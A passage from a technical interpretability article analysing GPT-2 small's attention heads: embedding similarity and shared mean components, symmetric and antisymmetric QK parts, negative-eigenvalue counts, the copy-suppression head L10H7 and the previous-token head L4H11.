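A cosine similarity of 0.5 is very high for raw embeddings. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) compared all pairs of GPT-2 small's token embeddings and found an average cosine of 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Half of all pairs lie between 0.23 and 0.30. A value of 0.5 is more than four standard deviations above the average. If the values followed a normal distribution, a typical token would have less than one neighbour that close. Real words have more because of variants such as "car" and "cars", but a similarity of 0.5 is still typical only of a token's most closely related tokens.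 The same value would be unusually low among processed embeddings.

### How a shared component raises every similarity

Adding the same vector to every embedding can shift similarities in this way. Suppose that u and v are embeddings of length 1, and that m is a vector perpendicular to both with a squared length of 4. The dot product of u + m and v + m is u · v + 4, and each of the new vectors has a squared length of 5. Their cosine similarity is therefore

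(u · v + 4) / 5

| Cosine before adding m | Cosine after adding m |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 0.7 |

The difference between the two embeddings is still u − v, because m cancels, but the two unrelated words now have a similarity of 0.8. That is higher than the 0.72 between "car" and "cars" in GPT-2's raw embeddings.

The effect on attention can be much smaller. Because the score is bilinear, the new score is the sum of four terms:

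u W_QK vᵀ + u W_QK mᵀ + m W_QK vᵀ + m W_QK mᵀ

Softmax removes the second and fourth terms because they are the same for every key. The third can favour certain keys whatever the query, but the first, which compares the two tokens, is unchanged. LayerNorm wouldn't remove m, because it subtracts the average of each vector's own 768 entries, not the average over all tokens. Since m makes every vector longer, LayerNorm would shrink the parts that distinguish tokens, but larger weights in the head could compensate.

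GPT-2's internal vectors have a large shared component. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found one in the residual stream of all four sizes of GPT-2. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 between random words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, rising to almost 1 in the last layer.

The geometry reported in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) fits these numbers. The study found an average vector for each token and the common centre of these averages. In GPT-2's early and middle layers, a token's typical distance from the centre is about 0.8 times the centre's distance from zero. If the parts that distinguish tokens are perpendicular to the centre and to each other, two tokens have a cosine similarity of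 1/(1 + 0.8²), or 0.61. In the last layer, where the ratio falls to 0.3, the same formula gives 0.92.

This suggests a rough correction for the two peaks. Let b be the average cosine between unrelated tokens. If the vectors would have equal lengths without the shared component, removing it turns an observed cosine c into

(c − b) / (1 − b)

For head 9, where b = 0.27, the correction moves the peak from 0.5 to 0.32. For L1H5, b is probably between 0.6 and 0.9, where most pairs are, which would put the corrected peak between 0.88 (if b = 0.6) and 0.5 (if b = 0.9). The two heads may well favour different degrees of similarity, but the size of the difference depends heavily on L1H5's b, which can't be determined from the curve alone. The correction also accounts only for the shared component. MLP0 is nonlinear and changes the token-specific parts as well, so two words can become more or less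 similar for reasons unrelated to m.

Researchers who compare embeddings often subtract the average vector before computing cosines. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) did so for six large recent language models, following a 2018 study by Mu and Viswanath. That study found that word vectors also share a few dominant directions that reflect how common a word is rather than what it means, so subtracting the average may not be enough. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) describes a continuing debate over whether the shared average itself makes similarities unreliable or is a symptom of other biases, such as word frequency.

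A simple alternative for the two GPT-2 heads would be to rank the keys for each query from most to least similar, then plot the scores against rank to see where they peak. Adding a perpendicular vector to embeddings of equal length changes every cosine but not their order, so ranks would be easier to compare across layers.

Even a well-placed peak would not identify the relation a head responds to, because pairs with the same similarity might be two colours, a noun and its plural, or two strings from web pages. The list for "red" is more informative about L1H5 than the value 0.95, because other colours score high on it and variants of "red" do not.

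### Directions that suppress repeats

To explain how a single matrix could produce this pattern, Migliarini split L1H5's QK matrix into its symmetric and antisymmetric parts. The symmetric part alone reproduced the behaviour, with high scores inside the categories and low scores on the diagonal. The antisymmetric part had a negligible effect, although it isn't an especially small matrix. Its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any vector, is 1.35, compared with 1.86 for the symmetric part. Yet its scores are much lower, so the processed embeddings probably have only small components in the directions it stretches most.

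Part of this result follows from algebra. Write s for the full score and S for the score from the symmetric part. The antisymmetric contributions to the two directions cancel, so

s(cat, dog) + s(dog, cat) = 2 S(cat, dog)

If a head scores "dog" above "cat" when attending from "cat", and "cat" above "dog" when attending from "dog", then the symmetric part's score S(cat, dog) must exceed the average of S(cat, cat) and S(dog, dog). Any head with such a mutual preference must therefore have it in its symmetric part. The experiment's new finding is that the antisymmetric part barely changes the preference.

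The "succession" label implies an order, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday", but a symmetric matrix gives the pair the same score in both directions. If L1H5 helps the model continue a series, the order has to come mainly from something other than these scores, such as the OV circuit.

Migliarini's proposed mechanism relies on the eigenvalues of the symmetric part. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only multiplies a vector by a number, the eigenvalue. With p_k for an eigenvector of length 1 and λ_k for its eigenvalue, the scores of a token x with itself and with another token y are

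S(x, x) = Σ_k λ_k (x · p_k)²

S(x, y) = Σ_k λ_k (x · p_k)(y · p_k)

A token's score with itself uses the square of its component along each direction, so a direction with a negative eigenvalue can only lower that score. Migliarini calls these suppressive directions. The same direction can raise the score between two different tokens if their components along it have opposite signs. In the toy head with *cat* as (1, 1) and *dog* as (1, −1), the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so *cat* scores 1 − 1 = 0 with itself but 1 + 1 = 2 with *dog*.

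Migliarini computed 64 eigenvalues for L1H5, 33 of them negative, and tested the role of the negative ones by rescaling them. However, O'Desky later found negative eigenvalues in all heads examined. The mechanism also requires members of a category to be alike along the directions with positive eigenvalues and to differ along those with negative ones. The eigenvalues alone can't establish this, because it depends on the processed embeddings.

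## Whether negative eigenvalues explain the avoidance of repeats

Migliarini's count of negative eigenvalues and the rescaling experiment would give similar results in almost any head, including heads that attend to repeats, so neither distinguishes L1H5. L1H5 couldn't avoid repeats as it does without negative eigenvalues, but almost any head has them because of how heads compute their scores.

### A negative eigenvalue in a very small head

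A simple example is a head whose token vectors have two entries and whose queries and keys have one. The query is the first entry of the attending token's vector, and the key is the second entry of the attended token's vector. The QK matrix therefore has a 1 in the upper right corner and zeros elsewhere, and a token with vector (a, b) attends to itself with a score of a × b.

Averaging this matrix with its transpose gives the symmetric part, which has ½ in the upper right and lower left corners. It turns (1, 1) into (½, ½) and (1, −1) into (−½, ½). These two directions are its eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues are ½ and −½. A token's score with itself splits in the same way:

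ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

The token (1, −1) lies along the negative direction and scores −1 with itself, because its query and key have opposite signs. None of the head's weights are negative, but the negative eigenvalue appears because the query and key come from different entries. If both came from the first entry, a, the self-score would be a², which can't be negative, so there would be no negative eigenvalue.

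### The evidence from L1H5

Of the 64 eigenvalues computed, 33 were negative. To test whether these cause the avoidance of repeats, Migliarini multiplied each of them by a number α and left the positive ones unchanged, then rebuilt the matrix and recomputed the token score table from the processed embeddings.

The experiment set α to three values: 1.1, which makes the negative eigenvalues a tenth larger in magnitude; 0, which removes them; and −0.5, which makes them positive and half the size. As α fell, the diagonal of the table, which shows each token's score with itself, grew brighter. Words of the same category still scored high with one another. Migliarini concluded that adjusting the eigenvalues controls whether tokens attend to themselves, and described the causal link between the eigenvalues and this behaviour as possible.

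### Every head has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones

To find out whether 33 out of 64 is unusual, O'Desky examined all 9,512 heads of fourteen language models, from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to Mistral Small with 24 billion. The models use queries and keys of 64, 80 or 128 entries and handle position in three different ways. In every head, the symmetric part had twice as many nonzero eigenvalues as the query has entries, and exactly half of them were negative.

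O'Desky then proved that this follows from how a head computes its scores. In GPT-2 small, a query and a key together have 128 entries. The theorem requires that no entry be redundant, meaning that for any 128 numbers, some vector x produces them. The symmetric part then has 64 positive eigenvalues, 64 negative ones and 640 zeros.

The proof first shows that at most 64 eigenvalues are positive and at most 64 are negative. The vectors whose query is zero form a space of at least 768 − 64 = 704 dimensions, and each of them has a self-score of zero. The eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues span a space in which every nonzero vector has a positive self-score, so the two spaces share only the zero vector. Their dimensions therefore add up to at most 768, so there are at most 64 positive eigenvalues. The same argument applies to the negative ones.

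The symmetric part sends a vector to zero only if the vector's query and key are both zero. This imposes 128 independent conditions, so the vectors sent to zero form a 640-dimensional space. The other 128 eigenvalues must be nonzero, and the limits require 64 of them to be positive and 64 negative.

The small head suggests a quicker way to see the same result. With q for a token's query and k for its key, the self-score is

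q · k = ¼|q + k|² − ¼|q − k|²

This is a sum of 64 squares with a plus sign and 64 with a minus sign. By Sylvester's law of inertia, mentioned in the discussion of head 9, every way of writing the score as a signed sum of independent squares has 64 of each sign.

Weights that break the theorem's condition are very rare because they must satisfy exact equations, which random numbers almost never do. L1H5 would therefore have had 64 negative eigenvalues before training began. A head that uses the same matrix for queries and keys is an exception. Its self-score is |q|², so it has no negative eigenvalues. *Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* (Cirrincione, 2026) also notes this exception, and reports that about half the eigenvalues were negative in all twelve matrices of a trained model with a different attention design. Cirrincione's explanation is that nothing in gradient descent discourages negative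 eigenvalues. O'Desky's theorem gives a stronger reason for ordinary heads, which is that training could hardly produce weights without them.

The theorem also corrects the count for L1H5. The symmetric part of its QK matrix can have up to 128 nonzero eigenvalues, because it combines the matrix with its transpose and each has at most 64 independent rows. As O'Desky explains, Migliarini's 33 negative eigenvalues are only those among the 64 largest by size. Computing 64 looks natural because that is the limit for the QK matrix alone. The theorem implies that the other 64 contain 31 negative and 33 positive eigenvalues.

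The original figure still gives a little information about L1H5. If its positive eigenvalues were much larger in magnitude than its negative ones, few of the largest 64 would be negative. Since 33 of them are, almost exactly half, the positive and negative eigenvalues are probably similar in magnitude.

Sylvester's law also implies that any two symmetric parts with 64 positive eigenvalues, 64 negative ones and 640 zeros are the same up to an invertible change of coordinates. This applies to L1H5, which avoids repeats, and L0H1, which attends to them. The difference in their behavior must therefore come from how the token vectors are placed relative to each head's matrix, which a count of eigenvalues doesn't measure.

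### What training does change

Training makes most heads more symmetric than random weights would. O'Desky measured symmetry as the sum of the squared entries in the symmetric part of a head's QK matrix, divided by the same sum for the whole matrix. Random weights give a ratio just above one half. In each of the fourteen models, between 76 and 99 per cent of the heads exceeded the random value.

*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial explanation. Whenever token j helps a model predict token i, training adds a multiple of the matrix x_iᵀ x_j to the QK matrix. A model such as BERT learns to predict missing tokens from the text on both sides, so token i also helps to predict token j, which adds roughly the transpose. Their sum is nearly symmetric. GPT-2 learns to predict each token only from earlier ones, so the second addition is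 missing.

Saponati and colleagues found this difference in trained models from many families. Models trained to use the text on both sides of a token had more symmetric QK matrices than models trained like GPT-2, which use only the text before it. Symmetry also seems to help the two-sided models learn. When they started four-layer two-sided models with symmetric QK matrices, the models reached the usual final loss up to 73 per cent sooner. The gain in twelve-layer models ranged from nothing to 35 per cent.

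This theory doesn't explain why GPT-2's heads tend towards symmetry, which O'Desky lists as an open question. But in models that Saponati and colleagues trained to predict the next token, the matrices were almost non-symmetric, with strong antisymmetric parts in the middle layers. Saponati and colleagues scored whole layers, while O'Desky scored single heads, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

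GPT-2 small's loss also depends more on the symmetric part than on the antisymmetric part. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, replaced each head's QK matrix with either its symmetric or its antisymmetric part and measured how much the model's loss on ordinary text increased. Summed over the 144 heads, the increase was 2.60 when only the antisymmetric part remained and 0.39 when only the symmetric part remained. *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (2026) likewise found that the symmetric part dominates in 1,776 heads from five models.

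Removing the antisymmetric part did not raise the loss on ordinary text by more than 0.02 in any head that Li tested, so L1H5 is not unusual in working without it. A few heads that depend on order are exceptions. For L5H1, an induction head, removing it raised the loss on repeated sequences from 0.21 to 1.77.

Training also changes the sizes of the eigenvalues, though not how many there are of each sign. O'Desky pairs the positive eigenvalues with the negative ones, largest with largest, and compares their sizes. A head is Type II if the sizes nearly match, meaning that the squared differences within pairs add up to at most 2 per cent of the sum of all squared eigenvalues. Otherwise, it is Type I+ if the positive eigenvalues are larger overall and Type I− if the negative ones are. In most heads, the negative eigenvalues are roughly a fixed multiple of their positive partners. If the multiple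 were exact, a head would be Type II as long as the smaller eigenvalue in each pair was at least 82 per cent the size of the larger.

| Model | Type I+ | Type II | Type I− |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36.8% | 34.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 64.3% | 22.6% | 13.1% |
| OPT-350M | 78.9% | 20.8% | 0.3% |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 23.2% | 55.2% | 21.6% |
| All fourteen models | 57.4% | 28.5% | 14.1% |

Heads with random weights lie close to an exact match, so training has moved about two thirds of GPT-2 small's heads away from it. The direction varies widely between models, and O'Desky has no explanation for this.

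### Why the sizes matter more than the count

The balance between positive and negative eigenvalues does relate to how heads treat repeated tokens. Li calculated the positive eigenvalues' share of the total size of a QK matrix's eigenvalues, using the matrix itself rather than its symmetric part. Across GPT-2 small's heads, this share had a correlation of 0.96 with how strongly tokens match themselves in the token score table.

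A simple model shows why one would expect negative eigenvalues to make a head avoid repeats. Suppose token vectors were spread evenly in all directions around zero. Two different tokens would then have an average score of zero, while a token's average score with itself would be proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues, which is the same for the QK matrix and its symmetric part. A head would therefore avoid repeats on average if its negative eigenvalues outweighed its positive ones in total, and favour them if the reverse were true. If the two balanced, a repeat would score the same on average as a different token.

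L1H5 seems close to this balance, since 33 of its 64 largest eigenvalues are negative. The balance could help explain why its self-scores are unremarkable, but not why the score from "red" to "blue" is so high. Even the prediction about repeats is rough, because GPT-2's vectors share a large component and so are far from evenly spread.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, also interprets negative eigenvalues as suppression, but takes them from a different matrix. Adhikari trained a one-layer model with two heads to find which of two names a short sequence doesn't repeat. The vocabulary has only eight tokens, so the whole score table is an eight-by-eight matrix, and Adhikari computed its eigenvalues directly. One head had an eigenvalue of about −17.5, while the other head's most negative eigenvalue was about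 −5.2.

The signs of the eigenvalues are more informative in a score table, because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which consists of the tokens' self-scores. In the first of these heads the sum is clearly negative, so its tokens' self-scores are negative on average. Whether the head avoids repeats also depends on the other scores in each row. If those are even lower, softmax gives the repeat the most attention.

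The sizes and shape of the spectrum can help to classify heads but, as O'Desky warns, don't by themselves show what a head computes. The blog post *spectral taxonomy of qk circuits in transformer models* sorted the heads of several model families into classes by the distribution of their singular values, and left whether the classes differ in function for future work.

Li also found that training can produce the same behaviour with very different spectra. In small two-layer models with learned position embeddings, Li penalised the antisymmetric part so heavily that it almost vanished. These models still learned to continue repeated patterns as well as unrestricted models did, but they took about 1,740 training steps instead of 600.

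### What the steering experiment could have shown

If α multiplies the negative eigenvalues, the earlier formula for a token's self-score, with eigenvectors p_j and eigenvalues λ_j, becomes

S_α(x, x) = Σ_{λ_j > 0} λ_j (x · p_j)² + α Σ_{λ_j < 0} λ_j (x · p_j)²

The second sum is how much the self-score changes when α rises by 1. It is never positive, because a negative eigenvalue can only lower a self-score. Lowering α therefore raises the self-score of every token, or leaves it unchanged if the token has no component along any negative direction. This argument doesn't depend on anything specific to L1H5 or to language. Practically every head has negative eigenvalues by O'Desky's theorem, so the brighter diagonal would appear in practically all of them.

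Two toy heads illustrate this, both using the embeddings from the first section, *cat* as (1, 1) and *dog* as (1, −1). One avoids repeats and has the earlier QK matrix, with 1 and −1 on the diagonal. The other strongly prefers repeats and has −1 and 3 on the diagonal.

| α | Avoiding head: *cat* with *cat* | Avoiding head: *cat* with *dog* | Repeating head: *cat* with *cat* | Repeating head: *cat* with *dog* |
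|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | −4.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 |

*Cat*'s self-score rises by the same amounts in both heads. Someone who looked only at the diagonal would conclude that negative eigenvalues suppress repeats in a head that attends preferentially to repeats.

The gap between the scores for *cat* and *dog* distinguishes the two heads. In the avoiding head, *dog* initially scores 2 higher than *cat*, but the scores are equal at α = 0 and *dog* scores lower at −0.5. In the repeating head, *cat* always scores 6 higher, because the two tokens have the same component along the negative direction and rescaling changes both scores equally. A steering experiment on real heads would therefore be more informative if it tracked this gap and included heads that attend to repeats as a comparison.

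The more interesting half of Migliarini's result is that the categories survived, which algebra didn't guarantee. At α = 0, only the positive directions remain, so related words must be alike along them. This supports one part of the proposed mechanism. But many other heads might show the same thing, as with the clusters, because related words already have similar embeddings. Running the same test on the other eleven heads of layer 1, which read from the same place in the residual stream, would show how common this is.

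### What mutual preference requires

The behaviour itself implies something more specific than the presence of negative eigenvalues. If tokens x and y each score the other above themselves, as *cat* and *dog* did earlier, their two self-scores add up to less than their scores for each other:

s(x, x) + s(y, y) − s(x, y) − s(y, x) < 0

Because the score is bilinear, the left side is the score that the difference between the two vectors would give itself:

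(x − y) W_QK (x − y)ᵀ < 0

For "red" and "blue" to score higher with each other than with themselves in L1H5, the difference between their embeddings must have a negative self-score. This is possible only if the symmetric part of the head's matrix has negative eigenvalues. But nearly every head has 64 of them, so the more informative claim is that differences between the embeddings of tokens in the same category have negative self-scores in this head.

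At Migliarini's two lower settings, α = 0 and α = −0.5, no negative eigenvalues remain in the rebuilt matrix. The condition then implies that no two tokens can each score the other above itself, whatever the embeddings are. Any head with this mutual preference would therefore lose it at these settings.

The very small head from the beginning of this section shows how much depends on the embeddings. Its symmetric part always has the eigenvalues ½ and −½, but different pairs of tokens get different results:

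| Pair of tokens | Self-scores | Score with each other | Difference | Self-score of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 1 and 1 | −1 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | (0, −1) | 0 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 1) | 2 and 2 | 2.5 | (−1, 1) | −1 |

The scores between tokens come from the symmetric part. (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each score higher with themselves than with each other, while (1, 2) and (2, 1) each score higher with each other than with themselves. The tokens in the second pair have positive self-scores and lie mainly along the positive direction. They have the same component in that direction and differ only along the negative one. So a token can score higher with another token than with itself without having a negative self-score or lying mostly along a negative direction.

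The converse of the condition doesn't hold for the full QK matrix. In the very small head, the score from (1, 2) to (2, 1) is 1, and the score in the other direction is 4. Their average is the 2.5 in the table, but the self-score of (1, 2) is 2, which is higher than its score of 1 for (2, 1). A negative value for the difference guarantees only that the average of the two tokens' scores for each other is higher than the average of their self-scores. In L1H5 the antisymmetric part is too weak for this distinction to matter much.

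### Measuring the differences in the embeddings

Calculating (x − y) W_QK (x − y)ᵀ for every pair of colours, using L1H5's processed embeddings, would add no information to the token score table, because each value can be calculated from four of the table's entries. Testing the mechanism requires finding where the differences x − y lie in the embedding space.

One could test the mechanism by splitting each difference between embeddings into components along the 128 eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. A random difference would have on average 64/768, or about 8 per cent, of its squared length along the negative directions and the same share along the positive ones. If the proposed mechanism is right, the difference between "red" and "blue" should have an unusually large component along directions with strongly negative eigenvalues and a small one along directions with strongly positive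 ones. The difference between the average colour and the average of all words should show the opposite pattern.

This is close to the first account of head 9, in which a shared category raises the score and individuality lowers it. Using differences cancels the category part, so it doesn't have to be defined first. Within a category, the average self-score of the differences also has the same sign as that of the individual parts, which remain after subtracting the category's average from each member.

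The next step would be to check whether the same directions work for many categories. One could pick the negative directions that best distinguish one colour from another and one day from another, then test them on animals and numbers. If they worked there too, L1H5 would have a general way of telling members of a category apart. If each category needed its own directions, the head would be more like a collection of narrow rules, even though its scores for the tested words would be just as regular.

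Randomly chosen groups of words would be a useful control. According to Migliarini's formal description of L1H5, a token's score is higher with related words than with itself, but lower with unrelated words. If "red" and "violin" each score higher with themselves than with each other, the difference between their embeddings must have a positive self-score. L1H5 should therefore give negative values for differences within a category and mostly positive values for differences between categories.

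Head 9 of layer 0 must give a different result, because on average 97.7 per cent of the other keys score higher than the token itself. Even if the exceptions were spread as unfavourably as possible, in at least 95 per cent of all pairs, each token would score the other above itself. For those pairs, the self-score of the difference between the two tokens must be negative, whether or not the words are related. Head 9 therefore penalises repeats relative to nearly the whole vocabulary, while L1H5, if the description is right, does so only relative to words of the same category.

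## Two later GPT-2 heads, one that token vectors explain and one they do not

The score tables for L0H9 and L1H5 use vectors that depend only on a token's identity, because those heads are so early in the model that little else affects them. In later layers, the residual stream also contains information that earlier heads have copied and the model's current predictions of the next token, both of which depend on the text. Two later heads in GPT-2 small, both studied in 2023, differ in how much token vectors explain. L10H7 lowers the model's predictions of words that have already occurred, and token vectors describe much of this behaviour with the right choice of query vector. L4H11 attends to the token just before the current one, and no table of token pairs would show how it finds that token.

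### A head that lowers predictions of repeated words

After "All's fair in love and", GPT-2's earlier layers predict " love" again. Head L10H7 attends from " and" back to " love" and lowers the logit of " love", which makes the correct " war" more likely. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues named this behaviour copy suppression in *Copy Suppression* (2024, first released in October 2023).

Other researchers had already noticed that L10H7 makes the right answer less likely on certain narrow tasks. One task uses sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "After John and Mary reached the office, Mary handed a parcel to", which should continue with "John". Heads called name movers copy "John" into the prediction, and L10H7 then makes "John" less likely, though not enough to change the answer. In ordinary text the copied word is often wrong, so suppressing it reduces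 the model's loss on average.

To check this on ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5 per cent of positions where L10H7 reduces the loss most, which account for half of its total benefit. To see what the model would predict before L10H7 acted, they used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix. They counted an example as copy suppression if a token from the context was among the ten most likely predictions at that point, was one of the two tokens L10H7 attended to most, and had one of the ten logits the head lowered most. All three conditions held in 80 per cent of the sampled examples. However, the sample covers only cases where the head helps, and L10H7 raises the loss almost as often as it lowers it.

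### Choosing vectors for the query and the key

Looking for copy suppression in the weights requires a vector for each side of the attention score. For the side that identifies the token at the position of " love", McDougall and colleagues used MLP0's output on the token's embedding, which is the processed embedding without the raw embedding added.

At " and", the head has to detect that the model expects " love". The unembedding matrix W_U holds an output vector for each token, and the dot product of that vector with the final residual stream gives the token's logit, leaving aside the last LayerNorm. If earlier layers predict " love", the stream at " and" should therefore point partly along the output vector of " love". Using output vectors as queries gives the table

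W_Uᵀ W_QK MLP0(W_E)ᵀ

The row for " love" lists the scores of all possible keys when the model predicts " love", whatever the current token is. Copy suppression requires the highest score in each row to be on the diagonal, where the key is the predicted token itself. This was true for 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary, compared with about 0.002 per cent expected by chance.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embeddings and output vectors, so the bright diagonal might only mean that L10H7 matches similar vectors, as the same-token heads do. To test this, McDougall and colleagues also tried other vectors as queries. The table below gives the median rank of a token among all 50,257 keys when the query represents that same token. These ranks include the effect of the head's biases.

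| Query vector | Raw embeddings as keys | Processed embeddings as keys |
|---|---|---|
| Output vector | 166 | 1 |
| Raw embedding | 4,005 | 64 |
| Processed embedding | 4,171 | 78 |

All six results come from the same QK matrix. Using processed embeddings for both queries and keys, which suited L1H5, makes L10H7 look like a rather imprecise same-token head. The typical token comes first only when the queries are output vectors and the keys are processed embeddings.

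Raw embeddings and output vectors give different results here even though GPT-2 stores them in one matrix. The software used for the experiments rewrites the model's weights without changing its predictions. It multiplies the last LayerNorm's weights into the output vectors and subtracts the vectors' average. Raw embeddings keep their large shared component, which raises the scores of certain keys whatever the query, sometimes above the score on the diagonal. This probably accounts for part of the difference between median ranks of 64 and 1.

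The QK matrix can't show which of these tables describes the head's real input. The choice of output vectors came from the hypothesis that the model's prediction at layer 10 already lies along them and that L10H7 reads it. The evidence for this comes from an experiment on the "John and Mary" task, in which McDougall and colleagues replaced what L10H7 receives from the name movers with values from unrelated prompts. The head's attention to "John" then exceeded its attention to the first "Mary" by only 0.08 on average, so the name movers' output controls what the head attends to.

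They also traced this connection through the weights. For each of 141 names, they computed what the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 would write after attending to that name, and used the result as L10H7's query. The median rank of the copied name was 1. For L10H0, another head in the same layer, the median rank was 112 with one name mover and 140 with the other, which means L10H0 tends not to attend to names that have already been copied.

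### What the head writes

The OV table tests the other half of copy suppression, which is whether attending to a token lowers that token's logit. With the same vectors for the attended tokens, the table is

MLP0(W_E) W_OV W_U

For 84.70 per cent of tokens, the diagonal entry (the token's effect on its own logit) was among the token's ten most negative effects on logits, and for 98.86 per cent it was in the lowest 5 per cent. Many of the tokens the head failed to suppress were function words, and those such as " of" and " the" were among the least suppressed. In real text, when L10H7 gave a token more than 10 per cent of its attention, that token's logit was among the ten it lowered most in 78.24 per cent of cases, so the table predicts the head's output fairly well.

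L10H7 often lowers a variant of the attended token more than the token itself. In 42 per cent of the real cases, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head lowered most but was not first. In about 90 per cent of those cases, the first was a related form, such as " prison" when the head attended to " prisons". L10H7 therefore seems to act on a word and its variants together.

### What the figure of 76.9 per cent measures

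The diagonals describe L10H7's response to idealised inputs. To find out how much of its effect on real text copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from the head and measured how far the model's predictions changed. L10H7's output is a sum of vectors, one for each token it attends to, and they restricted this sum in two ways:

- **Output restriction:** from each vector, they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit.
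- **Attention restriction:** they kept the vectors only for the 5 per cent of tokens in the context that the model predicted most strongly at the current position, and replaced the rest with averages.

They then measured the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and those with the restricted head. Call this D_restricted, and let D_removed be the divergence when an average replaces the head's whole direct effect on the logits. The share explained is

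1 − D_restricted / D_removed

The two restrictions together explained 76.9 per cent. The output restriction alone explained 81.1 per cent, and the attention restriction alone explained 95.2 per cent. In the 1 per cent of cases where L10H7 matters most, the two together explained 88.1 per cent.

It would be a mistake to read 76.9 per cent as the proportion of L10H7's effect on each logit that copy suppression reproduces. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the error in the logits. If a restricted head reproduced a fraction f of every change that L10H7 makes, the remaining error would be 1 − f times the original, and the measure would give

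1 − (1 − f)²

This equals 0.769 when f is 0.52, so a head that did only about half of what L10H7 does to each logit would get the same result. This reading fits another measurement by McDougall and colleagues, in which the restricted head recovered only 45 per cent when they used the absolute change in loss, which grows in proportion to the error. It recovered 82 per cent when they used the average change in loss, in which helpful and harmful effects partly cancel.

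The measure isn't specific to copy suppression either. The same restrictions preserved more than half the effect of many other heads in layers 9 to 11, though L10H7 had the highest value of all.

The attention restriction keeps the head's real attention weights, so it tests whether L10H7 attends mainly to predicted tokens, not how the head finds them. McDougall and colleagues tested how it finds them separately, by recomputing the attention from the stream's component along each candidate token's output vector, without restricting what the head writes. This explained only 25 per cent. Adding the output vectors of related words, and a scale and an offset learned for every token in the vocabulary, raised the figure to 61 per cent, still far below the attention restriction's 95.2 per cent.

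The explanation of the key vector is also incomplete. In cases where L10H7 is especially useful, keeping only the part of the key input that lies along the processed embedding lowered attention to the most important tokens by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The query is understood even less well, and the researchers' summary, *All's Fair in Love and Love*, describes this as the project's main limitation.

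### What later work adds about L10H7

Part of the missing information about the query comes from the name movers. McDougall and colleagues split the name movers' outputs into a part along the predicted name's output vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributed slightly more to L10H7's attention, but they did not know what it represents.

A possible answer comes from *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, whose method learned pairs of query and key features for layer 10. The pair that contributed most to attention on names was the same in L10H7 and L10H0, and its key feature responds to names in general. The query might therefore contain a general signal that a name is likely to come next, which draws attention to all names in the text, while the output vector helps to select one of them. This would fit the errors of the version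 that explained 61 per cent, because in 39 of its 57 largest failures the real head attended most to a capitalised word. Removing the shared query feature and measuring attention to names again would test the idea.

The account of what L10H7 writes has held up better. Kissane and colleagues found features in the output of layer 10 that lower the logit of a token in the context, and L10H7 contributed most to them.

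It is less clear why such heads develop. McDougall and colleagues suggested that they might correct earlier heads that copy too readily, reduce overconfidence in general, or counteract a tendency to repeat the current token that arises when a model shares its input and output matrices. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracked similar copying and suppressing heads through the training of Pythia models. After 2,000 steps, copying heads in the 160-million-parameter model already favoured the wrong, repeated name, but the head that later suppresses this name gave its second mention less than 1 per cent of its attention. By step 3,000, it gave that mention 85 per cent. We would expect this order if suppression develops to correct copying, but Dahiya and Blondin do not settle why copying comes first.

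*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a head that suppresses copied tokens in a small model that sorts lists. This head runs in parallel with the head that copies the tokens, so it never receives the copying head's prediction, and a table that used that prediction as the query would misdescribe its input. Similar behaviour in two models therefore doesn't justify using the same query vector for both.

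### A head that finds the previous token

L4H11 attends almost entirely to the token just before the current one. Nearly half of GPT-2 small's heads attend more on average to the previous token than to the token at any other distance, but most of them also attend widely elsewhere. In L4H11, the token at the next highest-ranked distance gets only about a hundredth as much attention as the previous token. Kissane and colleagues also found previous-token behaviour in every L4H11 feature they examined.

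The obvious explanation is that the head uses position embeddings, so that the query for position 57, for example, matches the key for position 56. As the title of *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* indicates, these embeddings lie along a helix, so roughly the same rotation leads from any position to its neighbour. Some small models do find the previous token this way. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes a two-layer model in which a first-layer head's scores peak at the previous position when the input contains only position embeddings. In *Sparse attention 4*, Liu found that a toy model with a single attention layer could learn to copy the previous token with position embeddings, but not reliably without them.

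L4H11 doesn't need such precise position embeddings. Its attention pattern stays almost the same when GPT-2's position embeddings are averaged in blocks of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share one embedding. The model as a whole can still repeat " apple orange" in the right order with more than 99 per cent confidence, and its performance starts to break down only with blocks of 50 to 100. In layer 0, position embeddings are the only way to tell identical tokens apart, and among the heads of the first two layers, the averaging appears to matter mainly for L0H4 and L0H7, two of the heads that rejoin split words.

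### How the causal mask supplies position information

By layer 4, the causal mask also gives the model position information. If an early head spreads its attention evenly over the positions the mask allows, it writes an average over all positions so far, and this average changes a little with each new token.

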